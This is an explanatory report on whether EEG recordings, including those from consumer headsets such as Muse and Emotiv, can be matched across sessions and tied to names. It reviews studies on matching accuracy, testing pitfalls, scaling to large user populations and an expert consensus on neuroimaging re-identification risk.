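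For privacy, it makes little difference whether an identifying feature comes from neurons. An unusually thick skull identifies someone just as well as an unusual alpha rhythm if both affect the recording every night. The headset could also help identify its owner. Laboratories normally record everyone with the same amplifier, so its quirks can't help tell participants apart. But most customers at home have their own headset, and any peculiarity in its electronics would appear in all their recordings until they replaced it.

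Twin studies suggest that much of the individual pattern is inborn. *Regional differences in trait-like characteristics of the waking EEG in early adolescence* reports that these studies estimate the heritability of waking EEG at between 0.55 and 0.9, depending mainly on frequency band and age. Identical twins still differ. *Genetic foundations of interindividual neurophysiological variability* reports that software could tell them apart, although their brain profiles were more alike than those of unrelated people. These findings don't show how much of the pattern is neural, because people also inherit the shape of their skulls.

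In *Systems, Subjects, Sessions* (2017), Melnik, Legkov and colleagues recorded four people three times on each of four EEG systems to separate the effects of the person from those of the equipment. They measured the brain's responses to tasks such as hearing tones or looking at faces. Differences between people accounted for 32% of the variation, differences between systems for 9% and repeated sessions for only 1%. The two research-grade systems gave similar averages, but a dry-electrode system and Emotiv's EPOC headset each differed from at least one of them in at least half of the tasks. Four people is a very small sample, and averaging over hundreds of repetitions removes much of the noise in an ordinary recording. Still, the result suggests that switching to another kind of headset would make someone's old recordings harder to match to their new ones.

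Recordings made with dry electrodes while a person is at rest can be much less consistent. *The Feasibility and Test‐Retest Reliability of Wireless Dry‐Electrode EEG* reports reliability of 0.51 in one rest period and 0.21 in another, though with very wide margins of error.

Ugail, Wirt and Howard (2026) give the strongest estimate of how much EEG variation is particular to the individual, in *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*. They analyzed 15 people, each recorded four times over 199 days with 57 electrodes. Differences between people accounted for 70% of the variation in band-power features, compared with about 2% for differences between sessions. They kept every stretch of signal, including blinks and muscle noise, and they warn that the 70% is not purely neural.

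The 2% for sessions includes only shifts that all 15 people shared on a given day. If the cap sat a centimeter too far back on one person's head in one session, the effect would be part of the remaining 27%.

### How software matches two recordings

A matching system starts with reference recordings from identified people. It then processes an unidentified recording in the same way and compares it with the references.

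Kralikova, Babusiak and Smondrk (2022), in *EEG-Based Person Identification during Escalating Cognitive Load*, followed a typical procedure with 21 students and eight electrodes. They filtered out the mains hum at 50 Hz and everything below 0.5 Hz or above 95 Hz. To remove shared noise, they subtracted the average signal of all the electrodes from each electrode's signal. Then they cut the recordings into one-second windows, starting a new window every half second, and trained a neural network to identify which student each window came from.

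Simpler systems compute features that the engineers have chosen in advance. One of the most common is relative band power, the share of the signal's total power that falls in a given band. Ugail and colleagues calculate it over the range from 0.5 to 45 Hz:

relative power of a band = power in that band ÷ total power from 0.5 to 45 Hz

Dividing each band's power by the total power removes differences in overall signal strength. If a thicker skull halves the voltage at every frequency, the absolute power in each band drops to a quarter, but the relative powers stay the same.

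In this example with invented numbers, a company has named reference recordings from Ana, Ben and Chloe, and one unnamed recording. The unnamed recording has a power of 16 in delta, 8 in theta, 16 in alpha, 8 in beta and 2 in gamma, for a total of 50. Its relative alpha power is 16 ÷ 50, or 32%.

| Recording (invented) | Delta | Theta | Alpha | Beta | Gamma | Distance from unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
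| Unknown | 32% | 16% | 32% | 16% | 4% | – |
| Ana | 30% | 15% | 35% | 15% | 5% | 4.0 |
| Ben | 40% | 20% | 20% | 15% | 5% | 15.0 |
| Chloe | 30% | 10% | 25% | 25% | 10% | 14.4 |

To get the distance, the software squares the difference in each band, adds up the squares and takes the square root. For Ana, the squares are 4, 1, 9, 1 and 1, which add up to 16, so the distance is 4. She is the nearest, so the software names her.

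Now suppose the recording is Ana's, but she was clenching her jaw, which added 10 each to the beta and gamma power. The recording's distance from Ana's reference grows to 21.8, its distance from Chloe's shrinks to 10.4, and the software picks Chloe. Real systems are less fragile because they use many more features (Ugail and colleagues had between 60 and 800 per window) and often average over many windows, but they can still make this kind of mistake.

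### Measuring accuracy

The simplest score is rank-1 accuracy, the share of unknown recordings for which the system's top candidate is the right person. It depends heavily on the number of candidates, since guessing is right 5.9% of the time among 17 people and 0.9% among 109. The test also usually includes only recordings from people in the reference set. If the unknown recording in the example came from a fourth person, a system that always chose the nearest reference would still name Ana, Ben or Chloe.

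To avoid that, a system can accept a match only if the distance is within a set cut-off. With a cut-off of 8, the example system identifies Ana when she is relaxed but finds no match when she clenches her jaw. With a cut-off of 12, it wrongly matches Ana's jaw-clenching recording to Chloe.

The false accept rate is the share of comparisons between recordings of different people that the system wrongly accepts as a match. The false reject rate is the share of comparisons between recordings of the same person that it wrongly rejects. A stricter cut-off lowers the false accept rate and raises the false reject rate. Researchers often report the equal error rate, which is the value of both rates at the cut-off where they are equal. An equal error rate of 0% is perfect, and 50% is no better than chance.

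### Near-perfect scores from a single session

Many of the best-known results come from people who wore the electrodes only once. In *Individual identification based on resting-state EEG* (2018), 17 people repeatedly closed and opened their eyes. The researchers measured how much alpha activity changed at each electrode and identified people from the resulting patterns with 88.4% accuracy.

Neural networks soon raised the scores to nearly 100%. Kralikova and colleagues got more than 98% with their 21 students, whether the students were resting or playing a puzzle game. Du and colleagues used public 64-electrode recordings of 109 volunteers. When they trained and tested their network on the same activity, such as resting with open eyes, it matched at least 99.9% of one-second windows to the right person.

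In a harder test, they trained on the resting recordings and tested on the ones with movement or imagined movement, and accuracy fell only to about 97%. The change of activity alone cut the accuracy of an older comparison method, based on how irregular the signal is, from about 84% with open eyes to 16%.

Fan, Shi and Li (2021), in *CNN-Based Personal Identification System Using Resting State Electroencephalography*, used the same 109 people and reached 99.32% accuracy, with an equal error rate of 0.18%, from half-second windows and 14 electrodes. They chose the 14 positions to match Emotiv's EPOC X and argued that their system would suit cheap headsets. But the signals came from the laboratory cap, with the other 50 electrodes left out, so the experiment tested how many electrodes the software needs, not the quality of a consumer headset's signal.

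### Why those scores run high

Part of the problem is how researchers divide the data. Du and colleagues cut their recordings into one-second windows that overlapped by half, then randomly assigned four-fifths of the windows to training and one-fifth to testing. Each window shares its first half with the window before it and its second half with the window after. If they made the split after cutting, as their description suggests, both neighbors of a test window ended up in the training data about 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). In those cases, the training data contained the test window's entire signal. Kralikova and colleagues divided their overlapping windows similarly.

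Fan and colleagues avoided this by splitting each recording into training and test parts before cutting it into windows. In one experiment with all 64 electrodes, they trained on the first 48 seconds of a one-minute recording and tested on the last 12. Accuracy was still 99.5%, so overlapping windows can't be the whole explanation.

The rest comes from conditions that the two parts of a recording share. The cap hasn't moved, the skin under each electrode is just as damp, any electrode with poor contact still has poor contact, and the person is about as sleepy as they were half a minute earlier. Fan and colleagues left their signals unfiltered to preserve information, which would also have preserved slow drifts. A network can use any of this to recognize the recording without learning much about the person.

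*Adversarial Deep Learning in EEG Biometrics* (2019) found that a network trained to recognize ten people also learned features that carried traces of the recording session. A second network, trained to identify the session each window of EEG came from, detected these traces. When the researchers trained the first network to discard them, its accuracy on a new session improved by up to 6 percentage points, reaching as much as 72%.

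Keeping the test participants out of the training data does not fix the problem. Ugail and colleagues did this in one test, where the software had to decide whether two averaged sets of windows came from the same person. It was almost perfect, even in a collection of 395 people. But 380 of them had only one session, so when both sets came from one of those people, they also came from the same wearing of the cap.

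The remedy, known for years, is to train on recordings from one day and test on recordings from other days. *In-ear EEG biometrics for feasible and readily collectable real-world person authentication* (2017) called this approach "rigorous" and described mixing training and test data from the same day as "biased". Yet *Advancing Brainwave-Based Biometrics* (2025) found that most studies still used single-session data, a problem *Evidence of Task-Independent Person-Specific Signatures in EEG using Subspace Techniques* had already reported in 2020. Practice is improving slowly. *Data-Efficient EEG-Based Person Identification via Time-Interval-Based Multi-Positive Contrastive Learning* (September 2026) splits the PhysioNet volunteers' recordings 80 to 20 by time but adds a separate test across sessions.

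How much same-session testing inflates the results depends on the method. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems* (2026), a simple nearest-match system's equal error rate rose from 7.6% within a session to 35.4% across sessions, where guessing would give 50%. Ugail and colleagues' method held up better, with accuracy on 15 repeat participants falling from 98.7% within a session to between 75% and 82% across sessions, where guessing would get 6.7%.

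## Can a person be matched on another day, and with a consumer headset?

Matching gets much harder when the recordings come from different days, and how much harder depends on what the matcher already has. In *Interpretable Spectral Features for Cross-Session EEG Biometric Identification and Verification*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) recorded 14 people on two days with 64 electrodes. The volunteers squeezed with one hand or only imagined squeezing, and each trial yielded four seconds of signal.

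A support vector machine, a standard program that learns boundaries between groups of data, was trained on only the first day's trials. It picked the right person in 44.82% of the second day's trials, where guessing would get 7.14%. Adding some of the second day's trials to the training data, labeled with the right names, raised accuracy on the remaining trials from that day to 98.70%.

### One old recording or many

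Suppose a company has one old recording from each of 14 named customers and receives an unnamed one made on another day. The 44.82% accuracy applies here, so the company would get the name wrong more often than right but still do about six times better than chance. Three other programs scored between 35% and 47%, and a fourth only 20%. These scores are for single four-second trials, and the company could instead take the most common answer across the whole recording. That would probably help, but less than one might hope, because if the cap sat too far back that day, many of the trials would be wrong in the same way.

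Reaching 98.70% requires pieces of the same recording the company wants to identify, already labeled with the person's name. Chen and colleagues added 217 labeled trials, about a minute of signal per person. They picked the trials at random, so a labeled trial could come right before or after a test trial, and they acknowledge that their split does not remove this dependence. This setup makes sense for a login system, which can ask users for a minute of new signal, but someone who has a labeled minute of a recording usually already knows whose it is.

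The 98.70% figure doesn't show what someone could do with many old recordings, because those would all come from other days. Chen and colleagues came closer to that situation with a public dataset of 25 people who each had five sessions. They trained on the first three sessions and tested on the last two. Accuracy was 37.15%, against 4% for guessing, and rose to 77.41% once they used 5% of the later trials for training. At least with this software, three old sessions didn't make up for the lack of data from the new ones.

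The choice of features also mattered. Of the features compared on the public dataset, relative band power gave the highest accuracy, 58.47%, without any labeled trials from the later sessions. This feature ignores overall signal strength, which may be why it worked better across sessions. Ugail and colleagues also got higher accuracy across sessions, so 44.82% is not an upper limit on what someone with old recordings could achieve.

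### Months and years apart

The largest test of matching people over time is *Advancing Brainwave-Based Biometrics*, which covers 345 people who memorized words in 6,007 laboratory sessions over more than five years. The researchers trained a neural network on 230 of them and tested it on 100 others, comparing single seconds of signal from later sessions with each person's first session. The equal error rate was 10.28%.

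Errors grew slowly with time. The equal error rate was 6.7% after one day, 7.6% after a week, 7.2% in the second month and 14.3% after a year. It stayed fairly level through the third year and then rose steeply, but those last figures are unreliable because few sessions were that far apart. For a login system, a doubling of errors within a year is a serious problem, and the researchers recommend updating the reference recording regularly. The increase offers little reassurance to someone whose recordings sit in an archive, because 14.3% is still far below the 50% expected from guessing.

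Maiorana and colleagues followed 45 adults over three years and recorded each one six times. According to *Advancing Brainwave-Based Biometrics*, they reported equal error rates of 6.6% to 10.7% from five seconds of signal. In a later study, they trained on 30 people, tested on 15 others and reported error rates of 4.8% to 10.7%. Neither the data nor the code is public. Fallahi, Arias-Cabarcos and Strufe (2026) tried to rebuild the later method in *NeuroShield* and got substantially higher error rates.

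An old recording may also come from a different activity or even a different kind of machine. Wu, Ramdas and Wehbe (2022) studied this in *Brainprints* using magnetoencephalography (MEG). They describe how a match could do harm without any database of names. In their example, a university lab tests an experiment on its own members and publishes the data anonymously. One member later moves to another city and volunteers for a hospital study of early Alzheimer's disease, which also publishes anonymous data. If the two recordings match, and only one member of the lab moved to that city, anyone can work out who has Alzheimer's.

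Wu and colleagues reduced each recording to simple summaries and picked the person whose reference was most similar. They tested this on two datasets, each with four people recorded on different days. Summaries of the signal's frequencies, and of how the signal at one moment in a trial relates to the signal at another, identified people almost perfectly across sessions. A summary of how the sensors vary together was less accurate, at 72% in one dataset. With only four candidates, guessing would be right 25% of the time, so even a perfect score is weak evidence about larger groups.

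They also report that their summaries identify people across tasks and between MEG and EEG. The match between MEG and EEG is stronger evidence than the accuracy across days that the shared signal comes from the person, most likely, because a loose electrode or a noisy amplifier wouldn't affect two different kinds of machine in the same way.

### Real consumer headsets

Most of this evidence comes from laboratory equipment. The best test on a consumer headset is in *NeuroShield*, where Fallahi and colleagues used recordings of 30 people wearing a 14-electrode Emotiv Epoc X. Each person had four sessions, the first two an hour or two apart on the same day and the others two or three days later.

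The researchers trained their model on laboratory and hospital recordings from 15,762 people, then adapted it to the headset with recordings from some of the Emotiv users. They tested it on others, using each person's first session as the reference. The equal error rate was 14.75% with one second of signal and 9.57% with four seconds. Without the adaptation, it was 21.05%. A headset maker could easily adapt such a model because it has many labeled recordings from its own devices, while an outsider might have none.

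These figures are rough, because only part of a group of 30 was left for testing and some comparisons used recordings from the same day. But they show that recordings from a consumer headset can be matched across sessions, though with many mistakes. At an error rate of 9.57%, the software would wrongly match almost one in ten pairs of strangers, so in a search of a large database, false matches would far outnumber true ones.

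The same researchers also tried LaBraM, a brain foundation model built for general use rather than for recognizing people. Its equal error rate on the Emotiv recordings was 47.16%, close to guessing, and fell to 31.25% after they trained it for the task. A general model may therefore match people poorly until someone trains it to do so.

The best-known result for the Muse, a four-electrode headband, is much weaker than it looks. *MusicID* (Sooriyaarachchi, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2020) recorded 20 people wearing the headband while they listened to music with their eyes closed. Each person came two to five times, at least a week apart. The software identified them with 98.39% accuracy when everyone heard the same song and 99.46% when they heard their favorite songs.

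But the researchers trained the software on 80% of every session and tested it on the remaining 20%. Because the training data included part of every test session, the result doesn't show that the software could recognize someone in a new session, although the researchers claim that it did. When Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues trained on one song and tested on the other, accuracy fell to between 72% and 80%, even though both songs came from the same sessions.

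In the Muse experiment, the app saved readings only twice a second, and most of them were band strengths rather than raw EEG. So a company that keeps only a few band strengths per second may still have data that can be used to tell its users apart, at least within a session.

In *Person authentication based on eye-closed and visual stimulation using EEG signals*, Yap, Choo and colleagues (2021) tested Emotiv's EPOC+ headset on eight people, once in the morning and once in the afternoon. Accuracy was between 84% and 96% when people rested with their eyes closed and between 88% and 99% when they read words on a screen. With so few people and no recordings weeks apart, the study is weak evidence about whether someone could re-identify a user weeks later.

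Earbuds have even fewer contacts. *In-ear EEG biometrics for feasible and readily collectable real-world person authentication* describes tests with a generic earpiece on separate days. *One-Step, Three-Factor Passthought Authentication With Custom-Fit, In-Ear EEG* reports 95.7% accuracy with one electrode and cites an earlier attempt with a consumer-grade device that reached 80%. Both figures are for confirming a claimed identity, which is easier than picking someone out of a group. Accuracy can also overstate how well such a system works, because a system that rejects everybody is 95% accurate if only one comparison in 20 involves the right person.

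Sleep is the most important case for Muse users, but it has the least evidence. Duarte, Arlenghi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling EEG Fingerprinting and Sleep Biomarkers Using Generalized Weighted Ordinal Patterns*, used a single laboratory EEG channel, measured between the forehead and the top of the head. From 30 seconds of signal, their software identified the right sleeper among 31 people 63.9% of the time, about 20 times the rate expected from guessing. But the training and test data came from the same night. The public dataset had recordings from two consecutive nights for many of the people, and the researchers kept only the first night.

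*Capturing individual variation in children’s electroencephalograms during nREM sleep* (2026) has the same limitation. Using clinical sleep recordings from 821 Finnish children, the researchers told the children apart with excellent accuracy from few electrodes, but only within one recording session.

No published study appears to have matched users of a commercial sleep headband from one night to another, even in a small group. The closest substitute is a simulation in *Advancing Brainwave-Based Biometrics*. The researchers kept only the data from the four laboratory electrodes at the Muse 2's positions and trained a new network on it. The table includes this simulation and Duarte and colleagues' laboratory recordings alongside the tests on real headsets.

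| Study | Hardware | People | Electrodes | Sessions | Result | Different days? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallahi and colleagues | Emotiv Epoc X | 30, some used for training | 14 | 4, from an hour to a few days apart | Equal error rate 14.75% (1 second) or 9.57% (4 seconds) | Mostly |
| Yap and colleagues | Emotiv EPOC+ | 8 | 14 | 2, morning and afternoon | Accuracy 84–99% | Not tested |
| Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues | Muse | 20 | 4 | 2–5, at least a week apart | Accuracy 98–99% | No, trained on part of every session |
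| *Advancing Brainwave-Based Biometrics* | Laboratory cap, Muse 2 positions | 100 in the test | 4 | About 17 each, over up to five years | Equal error rate 18.18% (1 second) or 13.07% (4 seconds) | Yes |
| Duarte and colleagues | Laboratory sleep recording | 31 | 1 channel | 1 night | Accuracy 63.9% | No |

*Advancing Brainwave-Based Biometrics* also measures how much a change of headset hinders matching. The equal error rate was about 12.5% when the two recordings came from two similar laboratory systems, and 39% to 44% when one came from a third system with a different design. The researchers attribute this partly to the training data, in which very few people had used both types. Switching from a Muse to an Emotiv might therefore give someone some protection, but buying another Muse probably wouldn't.

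### Fewer electrodes, longer recordings

In the same simulations, removing 96% of the electrodes less than doubled the error, because neighboring electrodes pick up much of the same signal. The equal error rate rose from 10.28% with 93 electrodes to 13.37% with the Emotiv Epoc X's 14 and 18.18% with the Muse 2's four.

The position of the electrodes also made little difference. With groups of 12 electrodes from different parts of the head, the equal error rate was 15.74% for the front and 15.11% for the back. So the forehead may be a reasonable place for matching, even though the alpha rhythm is strongest at the back. But all these electrodes had laboratory-grade contact with the skin, and the simulation could not reproduce the poorer signal from a dry headband.

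Chen and colleagues found a bigger loss. Without labeled trials from the second day, accuracy fell from 44.82% with 64 electrodes to 26.42% with four. A Muse headband may do even worse. Its four electrode positions are fixed, while the researchers used software to pick the four most useful electrodes from the whole head, after using all 64 to remove blinks and muscle noise.

Matching is even less accurate with a single electrode. When Fallahi and colleagues tested their model on one laboratory electrode at a time, without adapting it, the equal error rate averaged about 33%. Knowing where on the head a signal comes from also helps. *Person-identifying brainprints are stably embedded in EEG mindprints* (2022) describes a test on ten pairs of twins in which the software could use only features shared across all 30 electrodes. It identified about 26% correctly, compared with 5% for guessing.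 Matching an earbud recording to a forehead-band recording would probably be difficult for the same reason.

Longer recordings can make up for some of this. With all 93 electrodes, using four seconds of signal instead of one cut the equal error rate from 10.28% to 6.22%, but using 32 seconds only brought it down to 4.59%. The gains shrink because a bad fit or unusual tiredness affects the whole session, so recording more of that session doesn't correct for it.

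A second reference session helps with that problem. The researchers also tested people on the first session after their reference sessions, which produced these equal error rates:

| Electrodes | One reference session, 1 second | One reference session, 4 seconds | Two reference sessions, 1 second | Two reference sessions, 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93 | 6.87% | 3.04% | 4.87% | 1.54% |
| 14 (Emotiv Epoc X positions) | 9.78% | 4.85% | 7.57% | 3.02% |
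| 4 (Muse 2 positions) | 15.01% | 9.10% | 12.74% | 6.39% |

In this dataset, a little more data per person made up for losing almost all the electrodes. The four Muse positions, with two reference sessions and four seconds of signal, did slightly better than all 93 electrodes with one session and one second.

### Many nights from one user

A regular user of a sleep headband might give the company hundreds of nights of recordings instead of two short sessions. The extra data would probably make up for much of the headband's disadvantage in having fewer electrodes and a poorer signal. Nobody appears to have tested this on headband recordings, but there is a simple statistical reason to expect it.

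Suppose one night's measurement has a reliability (intraclass correlation) of r. If the errors on different nights are unrelated, they partly cancel out, and the average of n nights has a reliability of:

R = n · r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) · r)

One of the dry-electrode results described earlier had a reliability of only 0.21. By this formula, the average of eight such recordings would have a reliability of 0.68, and the average of 30 would reach 0.89, slightly higher than the 0.86 that Ziogas and colleagues found with laboratory equipment for alpha power in adults.

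The formula gives an optimistic estimate if the errors are related across nights. Someone who always wears the band too low makes the same error every night, but that would help matching because the error becomes part of their pattern. Slow changes such as aging, a new medication or worn-out electrodes would hurt matching more. A company could limit their effect by comparing the last few weeks of a user's old account with the first few weeks of their new one.

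The closest study to a many-night experiment used 19 laboratory electrodes on people who were awake. In *Leveraging Multiple Distinct EEG Training Sessions for Improvement of Spectral-Based Biometric Verification Results* (2023), Plucińska, Jędrzejewski and colleagues recorded 29 people 20 times each over about 70 days. For each person, they trained a small network on between one and 15 sessions, then tested it on segments from that person's last five sessions and an equal number from other people, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

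Accuracy improved with more sessions, reaching 96.7% with 15, but there was no significant gain after about eight. To test whether variety mattered or only the amount of data, the researchers also used just three minutes of signal in total, taken in short pieces from 15 sessions, and accuracy was 88.2%. When they tested the 15-session networks on 23 outsiders, 3.1% of the attempts to pass as someone else succeeded.

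If headband recordings behave the same way, a couple of weeks of use might provide most of the benefit. But accuracy could also level off much lower with four dry electrodes than with 19 good ones, because averaging reduces random errors but can't restore information the electrodes never picked up.

Pooling nights also requires knowing which ones came from the same person, which is easy if the recordings carry an account code, such as Emotiv's OwnerID, or a headset's serial number. Someone could then compare all the nights from an old account with all the nights from a new one, instead of comparing two single nights. If a company removed every code and serial number and shuffled the nights, they would have to match each recording on its own, which would be much harder.

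Headset makers may also be able to train better matching software than researchers can. In *Advancing Brainwave-Based Biometrics*, the error fell steadily as the training data included more people, and the researchers estimated that data from 2,000 to 16,000 people might bring performance close to commercial biometric standards. That estimate now looks too hopeful, because Fallahi and colleagues trained on 15,762 people and still had an equal error rate of 7.71% on the same laboratory dataset with one second of signal.

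But those people averaged fewer than two recordings each. Fallahi and colleagues found that data from people with repeated sessions was better for training than data from people with only one, in two of their three test datasets but not the Emotiv one. A sleep headband company has such repeated recordings, with many nights per customer, often on the same model of headset.

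## Can a recording be tied to a name among hundreds of thousands of users?

Matching two recordings reveals a name only if one of the recordings is already linked to a name. Otherwise, the name has to come from other data in the file, such as an unusual combination of age, education and country of birth. Either way, someone has to pick the right person from all the candidates. For a popular headband, there could be hundreds of thousands of them, while most matching experiments have involved a few dozen people.

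### Who has recordings with names

Headset makers have the largest collections. Every registered customer who uses the device gives the company a recording linked to an account, and Interaxon reports more than 500,000 members. According to its privacy policy, Emotiv lets only the user and a limited number of staff see both the personal information and the EEG, and staff may use this access only for security and to provide the service. The company still has all the data it needs to search its users for a match to a recording.

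A company that buys a headset maker could get the same collection. Emotiv's policy allows it to transfer personal information in a merger or sale, but the buyer may use that information only as the policy allows. Emotiv doesn't count EEG as personal information, so it is unclear whether this limit applies to the recordings. The buyer might also have its own data on the same people. An advertising company, for example, may already know the ages, locations and daily routines of many headband users.

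Clinics can hold named recordings too. Myndlift's *Terms of Service* covers an online neurofeedback program, in which people watch measurements of their own brain activity and try to change them. Users register, and an app records their EEG with a Muse headband. A service like this could have named recordings from the same kind of headset as Interaxon's unnamed ones. Comparing the two would avoid the large loss of accuracy that can come from using different hardware.

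An employer, school or sports team that hands out headsets knows who wore each one and has a short list of possible wearers. Hunterbrook Media's *BrainCo* reports that BrainCo, a neurotechnology company, collected brain data from schoolchildren and US Olympians. The investigation did not involve re-identifying anyone, but a recording known to come from one class has perhaps 30 possible wearers instead of half a million.

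Police forces and login systems may add to the supply of named EEG recordings. An essay in Scientific American describes a Binghamton University project to confirm people's identities from their brain activity. It also describes companies that sell EEG-based interrogation techniques with funding from law enforcement agencies in several countries. A login system has to store a reference recording for every user, so if brain logins became common, they would create the kind of named database that is now rare.

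Research archives hold many recordings but usually publish them under codes, so an outsider can't learn someone's name just by matching a recording to one in the archive. The hospital or university that made the recording often can identify the person, because it keeps the key linking codes to names. Hanley, Yeh and colleagues (2026) note in *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* that brain data used to come from tightly governed clinical and research settings, and that developers now train general-purpose models on it.

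Hospitals also have good reasons to link records. In *Differentially Private EEG Feature Anonymization*, Sadiq and Toorani (2026) designed a system in which several hospitals share a secret key that turns a patient's ID number into the same code at each hospital, so they don't count the patient twice. The system leaves this code out of the data that other researchers receive, because a permanent code would make it easy to connect datasets.

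Chan, Kuo and colleagues (2018) argued in *Challenges and Future Perspectives on Electroencephalogram-Based Biometrics in Person Recognition* that even if someone broke into an EEG database, it would be difficult to identify the people in it. That is reasonable if the thief has only one file without names. But a thief who had unnamed recordings from a headset maker and named ones from a clinic could compare them to look for matches. If the headset maker's account table also leaked, the thief could look up the names without comparing recordings.

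These companies may not have good security. The ethicist Marcello Ienca and his colleagues found in 2018 that most consumer brain-computer interfaces did not use secure channels to share data, according to Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People’s Privacy?*. Ienca told the magazine he believed this had not changed.

### One search, 500 wrong answers

Suppose someone has an unnamed recording and compares it with named recordings from 500,000 users. The matching software has a false accept rate of 0.1%, or one in 1,000. The expected number of wrong matches is:

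wrong matches = (number of users − 1) × false accept rate = 499,999 × 0.001 ≈ 500

Even if the software also accepts the right person, that person is one of about 501 on the list, so a name picked from it at random would be right about 0.2% of the time.

A false accept rate of 0.1% is also much better than the results on consumer headsets so far. The best test on an Emotiv headset had an equal error rate of 9.57%. At that rate, the search would return nearly 48,000 wrong matches and miss the right person about one time in ten. A stricter cut-off would shorten the list but miss the right person more often.

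The more people a recording is compared with, the more likely a false match becomes. At a false accept rate of 0.1%, a login system, which compares each user only with the person they claim to be, admits one impostor in 1,000. At the same rate, a search among 20 people would produce a wrong match about once in 50 searches. The studies that Chan and colleagues reviewed had between 3 and 120 participants, far fewer than it would take for false matches to outnumber the right one.

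Age, sex and region can greatly shorten the list. In the table, half of the 500,000 users match on sex, 8% of those also match on five-year age band, and 2% of the remaining users match on region. These shares are invented but plausible.

| What the searcher knows | Users left | Wrong matches at 0.1% | Wrong matches at 9.57% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500,000 | 500 | 47,850 |
| Sex | 250,000 | 250 | 23,925 |
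| Sex and age band | 20,000 | 20 | 1,914 |
| Sex, age band and region | 400 | 0.4 | 38 |

With all three details and the better software, about two searches in three would return no wrong matches, so the right person, if the software accepted them, would be the only name on the list. With the accuracy measured on the Emotiv headset, the list would still include 38 wrong names.

To narrow the list of users by age, gender and country, the searcher needs to know these details for both the unnamed recording and the named users. Emotiv has them because it stores them under the same code as the recording. If a company deletes them, software may be able to estimate age and sex from the signal, but a wrong estimate would remove the right person from the list.

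The table also assumes that the right person is among the named users. If this is true for only one in ten unnamed recordings, ten searches with the better software and all three details would produce about four wrong matches and at most one correct match.

But software can rank the matches by similarity, which will usually place the right person above most strangers, and it can compare recordings from several nights. If the errors on different nights were unrelated, accepting only people who matched on two nights would reduce the 500 wrong matches to 0.5. The real improvement would be smaller, because two people with very similar brain rhythms are likely to look alike every night.

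A search is much easier when it starts with a known person and a small set of unnamed recordings. *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop on Medical Image De-identification* calls this a "population-to-sample" attack and contrasts it with searching the whole population for the owner of an unnamed scan. If a clinic has Maria's recording and looks for her among 30 unnamed volunteers in a headband study, it should expect about three wrong matches even at an error rate of 9.57%. At 0.1%, it would probably get no wrong matches.

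### The lesson from brain scans

No one appears to have tested EEG matching on hundreds of thousands of people, but magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) is a useful comparison. A head MRI also captures the face, which software can reconstruct and compare with photographs. Researchers therefore often remove the face from a scan before publishing it, a step they call "defacing".

Schwarz and colleagues tested this with 157 volunteers. Face recognition software matched 97% of intact scans to the right person's photographs. The software still matched 10% after one common defacing program had removed the faces, and 38% when the researchers filled in the missing parts with an average face.

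Jwa, Koyejo and Poldrack (2024) considered a much larger group in *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data*. They imagined a study of adults aged 20 to 49 in the Pittsburgh area, where about 865,000 people could have taken part, and assumed that the attacker had photographs of all of them and unlimited computing power.

No dataset of that size has both photographs and brain scans, so Jwa and colleagues ran a simulation. They gave each simulated person 1,000 random features and made a noisy copy of them. For each copy, the software picked the person whose original features were closest. The researchers adjusted the noise until the software did about as well among 157 people as the real face recognition had, then enlarged the population without changing the noise.

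| People who could match | What the attacker knows | Accuracy, face removed | Compared with guessing | Accuracy, average face added | Compared with guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 157 | The person was in the experiment | 9.6% | 15 times | 37.6% | 59 times |
| 6,500 | Black woman aged 25–29 | 0.8% | 52 times | 8.6% | 560 times |
| 70,000 | Woman aged 25–29 | 0.2% | 140 times | 2.4% | 1,700 times |
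| 423,000 | Woman aged 20–49 | 0.05% | 210 times | 0.9% | 3,800 times |
| 865,000 | Adult aged 20–49 | 0.03% | 260 times | 0.6% | 5,200 times |

For the defaced scans, accuracy fell from 9.6% among 157 people to 0.03% among 865,000. Jwa and colleagues concluded that the real-world risk is far lower than the small experiment suggests and that defaced scans would still meet US rules on de-identification. They were more worried about the 8.6% in the table, which an attacker could reach by adding an average face to the scan and learning the person's age band, sex and race.

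The result is less reassuring when the reported accuracy is compared with guessing. The population grew by a factor of about 5,500, but accuracy fell by a factor of only 320, so the software's advantage over guessing rose from about 15 times to about 260 times. In a large population, the software almost never picks the right name from a defaced scan, but the scan still contains information that moves the right person up the list. Someone with another way to shorten the list can combine it with the scan.

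A similar calculation gives a rough estimate for EEG. Chen and colleagues' software picked the right person out of 14 in 44.82% of trials from another day. If EEG features behaved like the random ones in the simulation, the software would be right about 0.1% of the time among 500,000 people, or roughly 400 times as often as guessing. Real features are unlikely to fit the simulation this well, and longer recordings would improve accuracy, so this is only a guess at the order of magnitude.

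Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) propose a more general method in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*. Their two-parameter model uses a technique's results in a small experiment to forecast the share of people the technique would correctly identify in a large population. Applying the model to repeated headband recordings would be a sensible next step, but nobody seems to have published such a forecast.

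Having many users doesn't always give each one much protection. *Expanding the attack surface* describes an attack on location and grocery-shopping data in which accuracy fell only slowly as the number of people grew. How quickly accuracy falls depends on how much each record reveals about its owner. A few seconds of noisy EEG may reveal too little to pick out one person among half a million, while a year of bedtimes, trips abroad and skipped nights could reveal much more.

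### What the experts concluded

In November 2026, a group of 26 researchers, including Jwa, published ratings of how easily someone could identify a person from different kinds of brain data. They wanted their paper, *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data* (Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues, 2026), to give scientists something to show lawyers and data protection officers when deciding whether to share data.

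The experts worked in three rounds. In the first, each expert listed data types and rated their risk without seeing the others' answers. Ratings ran from 1 (fully anonymous data with no unique features) to 5 (data that could easily lead to a name). A 3 meant the data had unique features that would be difficult to extract or link to a person. The 22 lists received contained 51 data types between them.

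The answers showed that some experts had rated whether the data could lead to a name, while others had rated whether it differed from one person to the next. For the second round, Pernet and colleagues combined the list into 34 data types and asked the experts to rate re-identification and "singling out" separately. Singling out meant how well the data distinguishes people, including across repeated recordings and different datasets, so it is close to matching and doesn't require a name. This time, the experts also received the published evidence for and against each risk.

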